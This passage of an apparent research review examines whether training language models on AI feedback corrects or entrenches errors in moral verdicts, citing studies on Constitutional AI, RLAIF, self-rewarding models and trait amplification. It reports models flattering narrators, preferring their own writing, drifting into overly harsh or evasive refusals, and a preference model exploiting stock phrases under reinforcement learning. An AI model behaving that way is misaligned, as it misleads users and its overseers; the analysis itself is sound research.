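The models may even have seen the answers. ETHICS appeared in 2021, and its longer commonsense cases come from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the writer behaved badly. Pretraining text could include the benchmark, the original threads or both. Alizadeh and colleagues don't raise this possibility in their discussion, but they could check it for at least OLMo2, whose developers publish its training data.

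The ICM paper acknowledges that people still need to verify the results and judge moral questions in context, that performance sometimes fell short, and that it is unclear whether the need for salient concepts comes from ICM or from the models.

### Judgments on which people disagree

Canavan and colleagues later tested related methods on harder cases, where another feature is more salient than truth. They replaced ICM with the repeated-labelling method, which takes less compute, and also tested several methods that read a model's internal activations. When a prompt mentioned that some character agreed with one of two maths solutions, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one of the solutions usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points.

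They found a similar problem with public statements that had separate labels for factual accuracy and political leaning. Even when the prompt asked about accuracy, nearly every method produced labels that matched political leaning better than accuracy. Labels that sort statements by party can be highly coherent, so a search for coherence can settle on them.

They also mixed maths solutions with political claims about what ought to be done. Ideally, a method would score the maths solutions as clearly true or clearly false and give the political claims middling scores. They measured the share of the total variation in scores that came from the maths, where 50% would mean equal confidence in both kinds of claim. No unsupervised method reached 60%. They acknowledge that the mixture is artificial, and they didn't fine-tune any models, but the result suggests that these methods may score political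 claims as confidently as maths.

*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) reports tests of ICM on contested questions. Llama-3.1-70B took on a persona, such as a person from a particular country, and ICM labelled opinions from that point of view. With these labels as examples in its prompt, the model scored 71.7% on a set of international survey questions, against 71.2% with true labels. On another set of opinion questions, it scored 81.9% with ICM's labels and 81.0% with true labels. Equally accurate but less coherent labels led to lower scores, as in Wen and colleagues' control.

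Accuracy improved substantially for Turkey and Jordan, showed no significant gain for Nigeria and Russia, and fell for Brazil. The model may know less about how people in some countries think, in which case its labels for them would be coherent but based on a poor guess. The successes also show that the same model can produce coherent labels for several groups whose opinions conflict. The set that the search finds depends on the persona, which a person has to choose.

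## Do value judgments meet the conditions of the theory?

Applying Wei and colleagues' theorem to value judgments means finding a counterpart for each of its terms.

| Theory | Value judgments |
|---|---|
| Input | A situation, such as a quarrel between flatmates, or a request with two candidate answers |
| True class | All the cases that deserve the same verdict, such as "the person asking was at fault" |
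| Pseudo-label | The feedback model's verdict |
| Neighbours | Two wordings of one situation, or two closely analogous situations |
| Separation | Permitted rewordings almost never change the right verdict |
| Teacher's accuracy | The feedback model gets more than two thirds of the cases in every class right |
| Expansion | Every small group of cases within a class has many more cases of that class among its neighbours |

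Pairs of answers need one adjustment, because the student has to keep choosing the same answer when the two swap places. If the feedback model prefers the first answer before the swap, it should prefer the second afterward.

### What would make a verdict correct?

The theorem assumes that each case has one true class. Whether a moral case has one depends on what the label is supposed to match. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for people whose judgments train a language model. They can extend the designers' judgments to cases that the designers have no time to look at. They can supply evidence about a fact or about what a community believes. Or they can hold authority, as a representative sample of the public whose choice settles the matter.

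If the correct verdict is the one the designers intend, the theory applies fairly directly. The designers can mark a few hundred verdicts themselves to estimate the feedback model's error. On Coyne's account, they can also overrule any annotator who disagrees with them, since the annotators' only job is to reproduce the designers' judgment. But designers usually write general principles, such as "choose the less harmful answer", and may never have formed a view on the particular case being judged.

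If "correct" means morally true, each case may have one right verdict, but nobody can look it up. Human judgments are then evidence of that verdict, and Coyne argues that the judgments of people with relevant expertise should take priority. A measured error rate is the rate at which the model disagrees with a proxy, such as a panel of experts, so it does not count mistakes that the panel shares with the model.

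Considered human judgment, meaning what people would conclude given the facts and time to think, is easier to observe, although annotation tasks mostly collect quick reactions. People may also still disagree after reflecting. Suppose 60% would still think it wrong to read a partner's messages in some situation and 40% would not. If the label should describe the community, the right label is 0.6. A hard pseudo-label rounds that to 1, as if everyone agreed, and a consistency penalty then pushes the model to predict the same for every similar case.

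Coyne's authority model is the furthest from meeting the theory's conditions. When a representative panel votes on a hard case, the vote creates the right answer, so the case has no true class before the vote. A model could forecast such votes accurately, but its pseudo-labels would lack the panel's authority, which comes from who the members are.

Standards also change over time. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulate assistants that keep a running estimate of their users' values:

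new estimate = (1 − λ) × old estimate + λ × the user's current values

With λ at 0.1, an assistant closes about 65% of the gap within ten updates of a sudden change. A model that trains only on its own verdicts gets no information about the change, which amounts to setting λ to 0. The earlier results on gradually changing data don't help, because Kumar and colleagues' method tracks inputs that shift while their labels stay valid, whereas here the right verdicts change for the same situations.

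### Does a rewording keep the moral facts?

A single fact can change a moral verdict. Reading a flatmate's letters is usually wrong, but not if she asked you to open them while she was away. The two descriptions differ by a few words, so a rewording tool that adds or drops that clause would violate the separation condition. A permitted rewording has to keep every morally relevant fact, such as consent, a promise or who knew what.

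There is some evidence that this is feasible. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) uses 2,939 posts from Am I the Asshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. A language model wrote eleven altered versions of each post. Some made minor edits, such as changing the weather or deleting a sentence. Others retold the story from a different point of view or added a persuasive remark. Two reviewers read 100 altered posts and found the core conflict intact in all of them.

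That is encouraging, but the theorem's condition is strict. A hundred checks without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. For a teacher that errs on 10% of cases, with an expansion factor of 6, μ must be below 2.5%. About 120 clean checks would establish that for a single rewording per case, but a case counts towards μ if any of its permitted rewordings changes the right verdict. If each rewording had a 0.5% chance of doing so, about 5% of cases with eleven rewordings would count. Lang and colleagues' condition, which is based on a random neighbour, would be easier to meet.

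Deciding which facts are morally relevant is itself a moral judgment. One persuasive remark about the other person in the conflict was "They've done this kind of thing before". Van Nuenen and Sachdeva analyse the persuasive remarks separately because changing a verdict might be a reasonable response to new evidence.

Actions and omissions are a harder case. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a driver who has hit a deer and a friend who knows how to kill it humanely. In one version, the friend waits for the driver's word, and the question is whether to have the friend kill the deer. In the other, the friend will kill it unless stopped, and the question is whether to stop the friend. Someone who cares only about what happens to the deer should answer yes to one question and no to the other. Answering no to both leaves the deer suffering in the first version and dead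 in the second.

Lee and colleagues count two such "no" answers as omission bias, a preference for inaction whatever the outcome. But many people believe that doing harm is worse than allowing it. For them, the two versions differ morally, so they aren't neighbours and a model needn't treat them alike. Lee and colleagues accept that their measure doesn't imply that either action or inaction is morally better. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues more generally that correcting such biases requires someone to choose which ones a model should have.

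Many verdicts also depend on degree. Arriving five minutes late to a friend's wedding is forgivable and arriving three hours late probably isn't, but a series of stories, each a few minutes later than the last, connects the two. The consistency penalty favours the same verdict for the whole series. Requiring rewordings to keep all numbers would prevent this, but stories could still drift in the same way through phrases such as "quite late" or "a bit rude". The spam example worked because there was a gap between the two kinds of mail, and moral cases probably have fewer such gaps.

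### How stable are the verdicts?

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave the original and altered posts to four models: GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B. The models could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or decline to give a verdict. On a smaller sample, the researchers also changed how they asked for the verdict.

| What changed | Share of verdicts that changed |
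|---|---|
| Nothing (three identical runs did not all agree) | 8.3% |
| Minor edits | 7.5% |
| A persuasive remark | 10.8% |
| The narrator's point of view | 24.3% |
| Explanation before the verdict instead of after it | 22.8% |
| Instructions moved to the system prompt | 22.5% |
| No instructions, with the verdict inferred from free-form advice | 55.0% |

Minor edits to a story changed the model's verdicts no more than asking again did. Changing the point of view had a larger effect, and retelling the story in the third person changed 27.3% of verdicts. Some of these changes may be legitimate, because the original posts address a forum with its own habits and a model might try to predict what that forum would decide. It's much harder to defend a verdict that depends on whether the model gives its explanation first.

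Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' responses were highly sensitive to layout changes as slight as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral views, which relied on one way of presenting the options, do not hold up. People's moral judgments also shift with order and wording. It is unsettled whether the effect is larger in language models, according to *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026).

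Yes-or-no questions cause a particular problem. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) gave 16 models 14 dilemmas, such as whether a repairman should rob a store to pay for surgery that might prevent his daughter's disability. The models had to agree or disagree with a proposal worded as either "He should rob the store" or "He should not rob the store". If a model treats these as opposites, its agreement rates for the two wordings should add up to about 100%.

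| Models | Agreed with "should" | Agreed with "should not" |
|---|---|---|
| Four small open-weight models | 24% | 23% |
| Eight US commercial models | 25% | 66% |
| Four models from Chinese developers | 37% | 79% |

The small models disagreed with about three quarters of the proposals, whether the sentence said "should" or "should not". The larger models were much closer to coherent on average, but not on every dilemma. On the robbery dilemma, the US models agreed 40% of the time that the man should rob the store and only 2% of the time that he should not.

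Human coders found that these figures overstate the problem. Of 102 responses that the agree-or-disagree scoring had counted as support for the action, they judged that 39 did not support it. In 25 of those 39, the model's written reasoning opposed the action, so the model had probably mishandled the word "not" rather than changed its view. This matters for AI feedback because training normally uses only the verdict, not the reasoning. Elkins and Chun also tried GPT-4o-mini as a coder, and it was right on 81% of responses but never used the categories for uncertainty or refusal. A feedback model that did the same would supply confident pseudo-labels for the cases that may have no true class.

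Omission bias is just as uneven across models. Lee and colleagues tested eight models on 218 scenarios with paired versions like the deer story. The share of pairs in which a model answered no to both versions ranged from 6.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55.0% for Gemma-3-12B, and the larger model had the lower rate in all three families they compared. But Gemini 2.0 Flash was not especially consistent, because it answered yes to both versions in 22.7% of pairs. Llama-3.1-70B was the most consistent, at 84.4% of pairs.

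They had picked scenarios on which a language model gave conflicting answers when it played five schools of ethics. This raised the average omission rate to about 30%, compared with 17% for a random selection, so the bias is worse where ethical theories disagree. A weakness of their design is that "no" always means inaction, so a model that tends to say no would get the same score as one that prefers inaction.

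Lee and colleagues built on *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* by Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025). They report that it found a stronger omission bias in language models than in people, but used only 13 paired stories and a few model families.

Written principles may help. When Lee and colleagues had models state the relevant moral principle before answering, omission bias fell on average and consistent answers became more common, though the models also answered yes to both versions more often. Asking a model to give an answer and then argue against it made omission bias worse. Lee and colleagues suggest that once a model has committed to inaction, its later reasoning may just rationalise that choice. Feedback models often work from written principles, which is a small point in their favour.

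### Are the first verdicts accurate enough?

These changes put a lower limit on the models' error. If a model gives different verdicts on two wordings that deserve the same one, at least one verdict is wrong, so its average error across the two wordings is at least half the share of verdicts that changed. For a change in point of view, this minimum is about 12%. The four models also agreed with one another on only 70.8% of the dilemmas on average, so by the same reasoning their average error is at least 14.6%. Both figures assume that every dilemma has one right verdict.

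An error of 15% is well within the theorem's limit of one third, but the limit applies to each class separately. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, verdicts that blamed the other party changed least often (8.9%), followed by those that blamed the narrator (29.8%), everyone (50.6%) and no one (54.0%). These figures are doubtful, because they can't average to the paper's overall rate of 12.4%, and the paper elsewhere gives 30.2% for verdicts that blamed no one. The ordering makes sense, though, with the models most stable when one person was clearly to blame and least stable when blame was shared or absent.

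*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) also found a sharp difference between clear cases and close calls. It compared two Gemma-4 models, one with 4 billion effective parameters and one with 31 billion, against crowd ratings of which of two arguments was better. When the ratings were close, the small model matched the crowd 55.0% of the time and the large one 57.1%. When the crowd strongly preferred one argument, the models matched it 93.3% and 95.0% of the time. These percentages exclude pairs on which a model declared a tie or changed its answer when the arguments were swapped, which the small model did on a third of all pairs.

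The quality of an argument isn't the same as the rightness of a verdict, but if moral verdicts behave similarly, clear cases would meet the accuracy condition but leave few errors to correct. Contested cases would have many errors, but accuracy on them would be so close to 50% that the theorem gives no guarantee, and in a ring of neighbours the wrong label could easily win.

Even a question with a standard answer can be hard for a small model. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma model identified the moral of a fable from five options only 56.5% of the time, so its error rate was 43.5%, above the limit of a third.

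All these error rates depend on human labels, which are unstable. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) analysed two datasets in which the same person had rated very similar material more than once on a scale from 0 to 100. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, the same person's scores differed by at least 15 points for 35.7% of the similar pairs. One annotator rated instructions for overriding a reactor's boron controls at 100 in one wording and 0 in another. In PRISM, one person rated the same exchange of greetings at 10, 50 and 100.

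The less consistent annotators in PluriHarms also gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, so their inconsistency isn't just random noise that more raters would average out. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's harm verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. A developer who measures a feedback model's error at 10% against such labels could get a quite different figure after changing which annotators are excluded. The consistent annotators aren't necessarily right, since someone can be consistently too strict. The evidence on wording is thin, because it comes from seven pairs of prompts, only three of which Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent in meaning.

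### Do wrong verdicts have right neighbours?

Self-training can correct a wrong verdict only if enough of its neighbours have the right one. A model that gives every wording of a story the same wrong verdict looks reliable, but training on those wordings can't correct it. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's data, 59.0% of dilemmas kept the same verdict through every minor edit, and 37.9% were stable under minor edits but changed verdict when the point of view changed. So if wrong verdicts do have right neighbours, many of those neighbours are probably retellings from another point of view rather than minor edits.

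None of this measures expansion, because a changed verdict could be worse than the original. Lang and colleagues' method for measuring it would need true labels for the original stories and the retellings. When the student disagrees with its teacher on as many cases as the teacher gets wrong, their bound guarantees an improvement only if c is above two thirds.

Three known biases of language models show how much the effect of self-training depends on the choice of neighbours. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave models the same content in African American English and in Standard American English. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026) reports that several models were more likely to convict the speakers of African American English and to sentence them to death. This error is systematic, but rewording any affected case in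 Standard American English produces a neighbour that the model judges differently. If the verdicts on the Standard English versions are right and outnumber the wrong ones, consistency training could remove the bias. But without labels, it could also settle on the harsher verdict for everyone.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues also cite a 2024 paper by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, who found that language models rate their own writing above other models' writing, even when human annotators consider the two equally good. In AI feedback, both candidate answers often come from the same model, and then the bias may largely cancel out. It could matter more when one answer comes from a person or another model. Rewording the answers may not help much there, because if the feedback model reworded them, it would put both into its own style and erase any real difference in style between them.

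The third bias is siding with the person who tells the story. On a set of everyday advice posts, De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues found that the small Gemma model, before any further training, sided with whichever party told the story in 45.3% of conflicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva cite work by Cheng and colleagues that also found models affirming both sides in nearly half of such conflicts. Both verdicts may be fair if neither party did anything wrong, but if one party was at fault, at least one verdict is wrong. Rewording the story while keeping the same narrator would not reveal that error.

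### A hypothetical example with 1,000 verdicts

Suppose a feedback model judges who was at fault in 1,000 quarrels, each described by one of the people involved. For each quarrel, it decides whether the person describing it was at fault, and it gets 100 wrong. Sixty of the errors are scattered over all kinds of quarrel, and the model judges most rewordings of these stories correctly.

The other 40 wrong verdicts are all on quarrels between couples, where the model always sides with the person asking. That person was in the right in 110 of the 150 such quarrels and at fault in 40. Rewording one of the 40 produces another story about a couple with the same person asking, so nearly all the neighbours of a wrong verdict are wrong too.

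Now suppose a student is trained with the penalties from Wei and colleagues' theorem, which are 1.4 points for contradicting a pseudo-label and 2.4 points for a verdict that changes under some permitted rewording. Suppose also that only 5 of the 40 stories in the block have a rewording that gets the other verdict, perhaps because it calls the partner a flatmate.

| | Penalty for correcting them | Penalty for keeping them |
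|---|---|---|
| 60 scattered errors | 60 × 1.4 = 84 | 60 × 2.4 = 144 |
| 40 errors in the block | 40 × 1.4 = 56 | 5 × 2.4 = 12 |

The student that minimises the total corrects the 60 and keeps the 40. Its error falls from 10% to 4%, and every remaining error is systematic. Someone who asks for advice after mistreating a partner now almost always hears that they did nothing wrong. The number of wrong verdicts that change under rewording has fallen from 65 to 5, so a developer who tracks only consistency would see an excellent result. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they rewarded Gemma for arguments that it judged to be good. The share of verdicts that depended on the order of the options halved, but the model sided with narrators about as often as before.

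The theorem didn't guarantee a better result, because its error limit of one third applies to each class separately. Suppose the person asking was at fault in 100 of the 1,000 quarrels, including the 40 between couples, which the model gets wrong. If the scattered errors are spread evenly, about 6 of them also fall in this class. The model then gets roughly 46% of the class wrong, well over the limit, even though its overall accuracy is 90%.

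The student would correct the block if it had more outside neighbours, with at least 24 of the 40 stories having a permitted alteration that got the right verdict. Replacing the couple with siblings or flatmates might provide enough of these, but only where being a couple makes no moral difference. If the quarrel is about an affair, it plainly does make a difference, so the alteration that provides the expansion would break separation.

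### Finding the block before training

The easiest check needs no true labels. The developer sorts the verdicts by type of quarrel and counts how often the model blames the person asking. In the example, the model never does so in 150 quarrels between couples, although it regularly does in other types of quarrel. Such a pattern could be accurate in principle, but it shows the developer where to look. The check depends on someone thinking to sort by type of relationship.

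Retelling each story from the other person's side is more direct. The model would side with both partners in all 150 quarrels, which would reveal the habit straight away. But adding the retellings to the training data as neighbours wouldn't cure it. When only one partner was at fault, each pair contains one right verdict and one wrong one, so the labels are exactly 50% accurate and the student has no majority to follow. A third-person version of the story might break the tie. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that such retellings moved verdicts towards shared blame or no blame, but had no reference standard to show whether those verdicts were better.

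To count the errors in the block, the developer needs true labels for the kind of case where they occur. A random sample of 100 verdicts would contain about ten errors, of which four would come from the block, and the developer could easily mistake those four for more scattered errors. If the developer instead labeled only quarrels between couples, 40 labels would reveal about 11 errors, all in the same direction.

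Other checks would probably miss the block. These verdicts would look reliable if we asked the model again, reworded the stories slightly or measured its confidence. A second model may not help much either if it shares the habit. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Part of that correlation comes from the method. Spiro subtracts the same yes-or-no outcome from every forecast, so even two models that always answered close to 50% would have highly correlated errors. Forecasts also aren't value judgments, but models from different developers learn from much of the same text, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent people.

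Human labels could also hide the block. Annotators who read only the asker's account may favour the asker for the same reason the model does, and their labels would then confirm its verdicts. Showing annotators both partners' accounts would make the check more independent, but everyday requests for advice rarely include the other partner's account.

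## What has training on AI feedback done to a model's errors?

The most direct test would sort a feedback model's wrong verdicts into scattered and systematic ones, train a student on all the verdicts, and count how many mistakes of each kind the student kept. No published study seems to have done this for value judgments. Researchers have mostly asked people, or another language model, whether the answers got better after training. That measures average quality, which can improve while a group of errors like the one about couples remains. A few studies also track the judge's accuracy, or the strength of one tendency, over several rounds.

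*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats AI feedback as using a model's probability of preferring one answer to another in place of a person's. The important questions are how far the two probabilities differ and how the difference affects the trained model. The review warns that bias, overconfidence or distribution shift in the judging model can distort the training goal.

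### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained an assistant to be harmless without any human labels for harm. They started with a model trained only for helpfulness, using human feedback. This model answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, criticised each reply using a written principle, and rewrote it. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten replies.

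The second stage was training on AI feedback. A feedback model, usually a pretrained model from the same series, compared the fine-tuned model's answers using one of 16 principles drawn at random. A preference model, trained on 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, supplied the reward.

Bai and colleagues first checked whether language models could judge which of two answers was better. They tested the models on 438 pairs for which researchers had chosen the better answer. Models already got well over 90% of the 221 older pairs right, so the researchers wrote 217 harder ones, mostly about subtle harms. Reasoning step by step before choosing made the larger models much more accurate. The trend suggested that models with more than 52 billion parameters would match preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

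An error rate below 10% would meet the accuracy condition in Wei and colleagues' theorem if it held in every class, but this rate is an average over only the easier pairs. The test also couldn't detect errors that the model shared with the researchers, because their own rankings were the reference standard.

The feedback model was also "reasonably well-calibrated" on these questions, meaning its probabilities roughly matched how often it was right. That calibration is probably why soft labels worked much better than hard ones. Step-by-step reasoning made the calibration worse, because the model usually settled on one answer in its reasoning and then gave it a probability close to 1. Bai and colleagues got the best results by limiting these probabilities to between 40% and 60%. To match a label of 98%, the preference model has to score one answer 3.9 points above the other, but a label of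 60% requires only 0.4 points. The cap therefore limits how much any single label, right or wrong, can affect the reward.

Crowdworkers compared the finished models in conversation and found those trained on AI feedback significantly more harmless than those trained on human feedback. Part of this gap arose because the human-feedback models were trained to an older standard. Their labels came from a period when workers tended to reward evasive answers, such as a bare refusal. The workers who compared the finished models were instructed to prefer an answer that explained its objection over an equally harmless but evasive one. On a favourable reading, this shows an advantage of written principles, because developers can change a sentence more easily than they can collect new labels.

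Training for too long produced a new systematic error, with models becoming overly harsh or adding stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies to hostile prompts. Bai and colleagues noticed this by reading the replies, and rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help. The preference model had presumably learned that such phrases go with harmless answers, and reinforcement learning then exploited the pattern.

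### A judge much larger than its student

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared AI labels with human labels for training the same model. RLHF and RLAIF stand for reinforcement learning from human feedback and from AI feedback. The trained model was PaLM 2 XS, the smallest of three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 language model, and the much larger PaLM 2 L produced the AI labels. Human raters then scored the results.

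| Task | Judge's agreement with human labels | After AI feedback | After human feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (preferred to those of the starting model) | 78.0% | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful dialogue (preferred to that of the starting model) | 69.1% | 63% | 64% |
| Harmless dialogue (answers rated harmless) | 72.1% | 88% | 76% |

The starting model's answers in the last task were harmless 64% of the time. On summaries, some of the gains came from longer answers. After a correction for length, people preferred the summaries of the model trained on AI feedback to the starting model's 59% of the time, compared with 61% for the model trained on human feedback.

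The judge disagreed with the human labels on 22% to 31% of pairs, but some of that disagreement comes from inconsistency in the labels, since two people agree on only about 73–77% of the summary comparisons. Lee and colleagues conclude that the judge does well at 78% agreement, although they measured it only on pairs where the annotators had a strong preference, which were probably easier to judge.

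On the harmlessness task, training on labels from a judge that disagreed with people on more than a quarter of pairs produced an assistant that people rated harmless more often than one trained on human labels. If the judge's errors were mostly scattered, the reward model could have averaged them out, as the theory predicts. But the raters judged only whether an answer was harmless. As Bai and colleagues point out, an assistant that answers every question with "I don't know" is harmless and useless. The 88% harmless rate could therefore reflect better judgment, more caution or both.

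Critics could also say that the student improved because its judge was stronger. Lee and colleagues themselves describe training a reward model on AI labels as a form of distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's outputs. When a large model judges a small one, it passes on knowledge that the small one lacks, so the gain is weak evidence that a model can correct itself. The word "self-improvement" is often used without making this distinction. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, a survey by Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), applies the term to any repeated learning loop that runs without continuous human supervision, even if it relies on outside teachers or reward models.

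### A judge the same size as its student

To test this, Lee and colleagues repeated the summary experiment with a poor judge, PaLM 2 XS. When they swapped the order of the two summaries, it chose the same position both times in 56% of pairs, nearly always the second position. PaLM 2 L did this in 18% of pairs.

The researchers reduced the judge's position bias by averaging its probabilities over both orders of the summaries. Suppose the judge gives summary A a probability of 0.2 when A comes first and 0.7 when A comes second. It has favored the second position both times. Averaging gives A 0.45 and B 0.55, which cancels the bias and leaves a slight preference for B. This works because swapping the order never changes which summary is better, and because the swap exposes the bias in every affected pair. Most errors in value judgments can't be corrected this way, because no simple change to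 the input exposes the error while leaving the right answer the same.

Even with the averaging, the small judge agreed with people on only 62.7% of pairs, so its 37.3% error rate was above the theorem's limit. People still preferred the resulting model's summaries to the starting model's 68% of the time, compared with 71% when the large model was the judge. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), and both figures were 59% after the correction for length.

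The reward model trained on the small judge's labels agreed with people on 66.4% of held-out pairs, while the labels themselves agreed with people on 62.7%. This may be the closest these studies come to measuring error correction directly, since the teacher and student were the same size and both were compared with human judgments. The two figures come from different test sets, but the labels were probably tested on the easier one, so the true improvement may be larger. The task was judging summaries, though, where people's standards are fairly uniform.

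Closer agreement between a reward model and people did not guarantee a better assistant. With the large judge, a simple prompt led to a reward model that agreed with people on 77.9% of pairs, and a more detailed prompt with step-by-step reasoning led to one that agreed on 74.2%. People still preferred the assistant trained with the second reward model. Lee and colleagues conclude that reward models have to be assessed by training an assistant with them and having people judge it.

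In another experiment, PaLM 2 XS replaced the reward model and graded each answer from 1 to 10 during training. For helpful dialogue, the judge and the starting model were the same checkpoint, yet people preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's 66% of the time. Li and Cai's result, that a student with its teacher's features gains nothing, doesn't apply here because the model learned from the judge's grades rather than by copying its answers. The gain fits the idea that judging an answer is easier than writing one.

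The way Lee and colleagues chose which version of each model to keep weakens the claim of self-improvement. They had an off-the-shelf language model compare several candidates with the starting model, and they also read roughly a dozen examples themselves. If that language model was larger than the one being trained, a stronger judge still influenced the outcome.

The study also tried to make the judge more accurate by sampling several chains of reasoning and averaging their verdicts, but this always reduced its agreement with people. Averaging, like majority voting, can't remove a bias that the verdicts share.

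### Judges that train themselves

These experiments used a fixed judge, but in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) the judge changed along with the model. In each round, Llama 2 70B wrote answers, scored them using a written prompt, and trained on the results with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones without a separate reward model. Fu and colleagues analyse a version in which the reward is instead the model's own log-probability.

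After three rounds, the model beat Claude 2, Gemini Pro and an early GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard that uses another language model to pick the better answer. Yuan and colleagues report that the model got better at judging answers as well as writing them. If so, later rounds had a more accurate teacher, which repeated self-training requires.

Later results are less encouraging. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) ran four rounds of the self-rewarding method as a baseline and compared it with a version in which the model also grades its own judgments and trains on those grades. After each round, the researchers measured how often the model's judgments agreed with a fixed set of human rankings. They also scored the model's answers on a test of two-turn conversations.

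| Round | Self-rewarding judge's agreement with people | Self-rewarding model's conversation score | Meta-rewarding judge's agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.0% | 7.91 | 57.7% |
| 2 | 64.1% | 7.89 | 66.6% |
| 3 | 60.2% | 7.98 | 63.4% |
| 4 | 61.5% | 8.03 | 63.0% |

Both judges peaked in the second round and then got worse. The self-rewarding model's conversation score kept rising, so a developer who watched only that score would have missed the decline. A second measure of agreement, which treats ties differently, also peaked in the second round. The changes are only a few percentage points and may partly be noise, and the meta-rewarding judge still ended well above where it began.

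Applying the theorem repeatedly requires assuming that the teacher stays accurate from round to round, and these numbers help test that assumption. Because the rankings came from people, comparing the judge with them also helps distinguish a more accurate judge from one that is only more consistent. But the numbers cover preferences about ordinary answers and aren't broken down by type of question, so they can't show whether the judge was developing a particular bias.

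A model may remain a good judge for longer when each step has a checkable answer. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), a model graded individual steps of mathematical reasoning and continued to judge well over several rounds, even though it was given no new training data for judging after the start.

### Does a tendency grow over repeated rounds?

A model that favours its own style when it judges could pass on a stronger preference with each round of training on its own feedback. Xu and colleagues (2024) found that in self-refinement, where a model criticises and revises its own output, the text can become more fluent while the model's preference for its own writing grows. The teacher and student share this systematic error, and the model's own score can't reveal it because the score rises as the preference strengthens.

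Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, cite that result and test the worry more broadly. An idempotent operation has no further effect when repeated. They gave language models one of seven traits, such as sycophancy, misanthropy or a superstitious optimism they called "lucky", then trained each new generation on answers written by the one before. GPT-4o-mini rated the strength of the trait from 1 to 100. They counted a run as amplification if, in any round from the fourth on, the rating was at least 15 points above that of the first model with the trait.

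In ordinary fine-tuning, each generation began as a fresh copy of the original model and learned to imitate the previous generation's answers. Traits mostly persisted or faded, and the few cases of growth were fragile. One model's "lucky" trait grew when training started from 24 examples of it, but with 26 examples the trait almost disappeared by the sixth round. The trait did not grow in any of ten repeats of the 24-example run with different random seeds. In a similar experiment with free-form documents, traits grew in 12 of 270 trials.

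This fits the earlier calculation about soft pseudo-labels. The training data contains the previous model's answers in roughly the proportions that model gives them, so nothing consistently strengthens the trait, and each imperfect copy can weaken it.

In preference training, by contrast, the lucky and blissful traits grew across most settings and became extreme in some runs. In each round, the researchers marked the latest model's answers as preferred and the original model's as rejected, then continued training from the latest model's weights. DPO penalizes moving too far from a reference model, but the reference here was the model at the start of each round, so nothing kept later rounds close to the original model. Each round acted like a hard pseudo-label, pushing the model in the same direction. When the researchers restarted from the original model every time, the growth mostly vanished.

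Most models that amplified a trait through ordinary fine-tuning also became incoherent, and some wrote little except emojis. Under continual preference training, the answers still made sense according to GPT-4o-mini, although the sentences became much shorter. Roe and colleagues consider this the most worrying case because a model can become considerably more biased while still seeming to work.

A favourable reading is that repeating a loop doesn't by itself magnify a bias, and that developers can limit the risk by restarting from an earlier model. An unfavourable reading is that AI feedback usually relies on preference training, so developers who keep updating the same model would be using the one set-up in which traits grew reliably. The experiment can't show which reading is right, because the researchers fixed the preference in advance instead of using a judge. The results show what happens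 if a judge always favours the latest model, but not whether real feedback models do. The ratings measure only how strongly a trait appears, so they also can't distinguish corrected values from consistent ones. Each trait had only 12 test questions, and the training sets were tiny by commercial standards.

Other research suggests that errors grow. According to Roe and colleagues, Ren and colleagues (2024) proved within a theoretical model of repeated learning that a model's existing biases must grow, and confirmed this for a bias towards answers of a certain length. Wang and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-2 became more politically biased as it trained on its own political writing.

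### When a majority becomes a larger majority

Feedback can also be uneven without being wrong. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied what models learn from a mixture of opinions, using American survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers. They wrote 25 variants of each training question and varied one group's share of the answers from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. The answers came from human surveys, so the study isolates the effect of training on a set of labels, whoever supplied them.

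They measured each model's leaning as

(answers that match group 1) / (answers that match group 1 + answers that match group 2)

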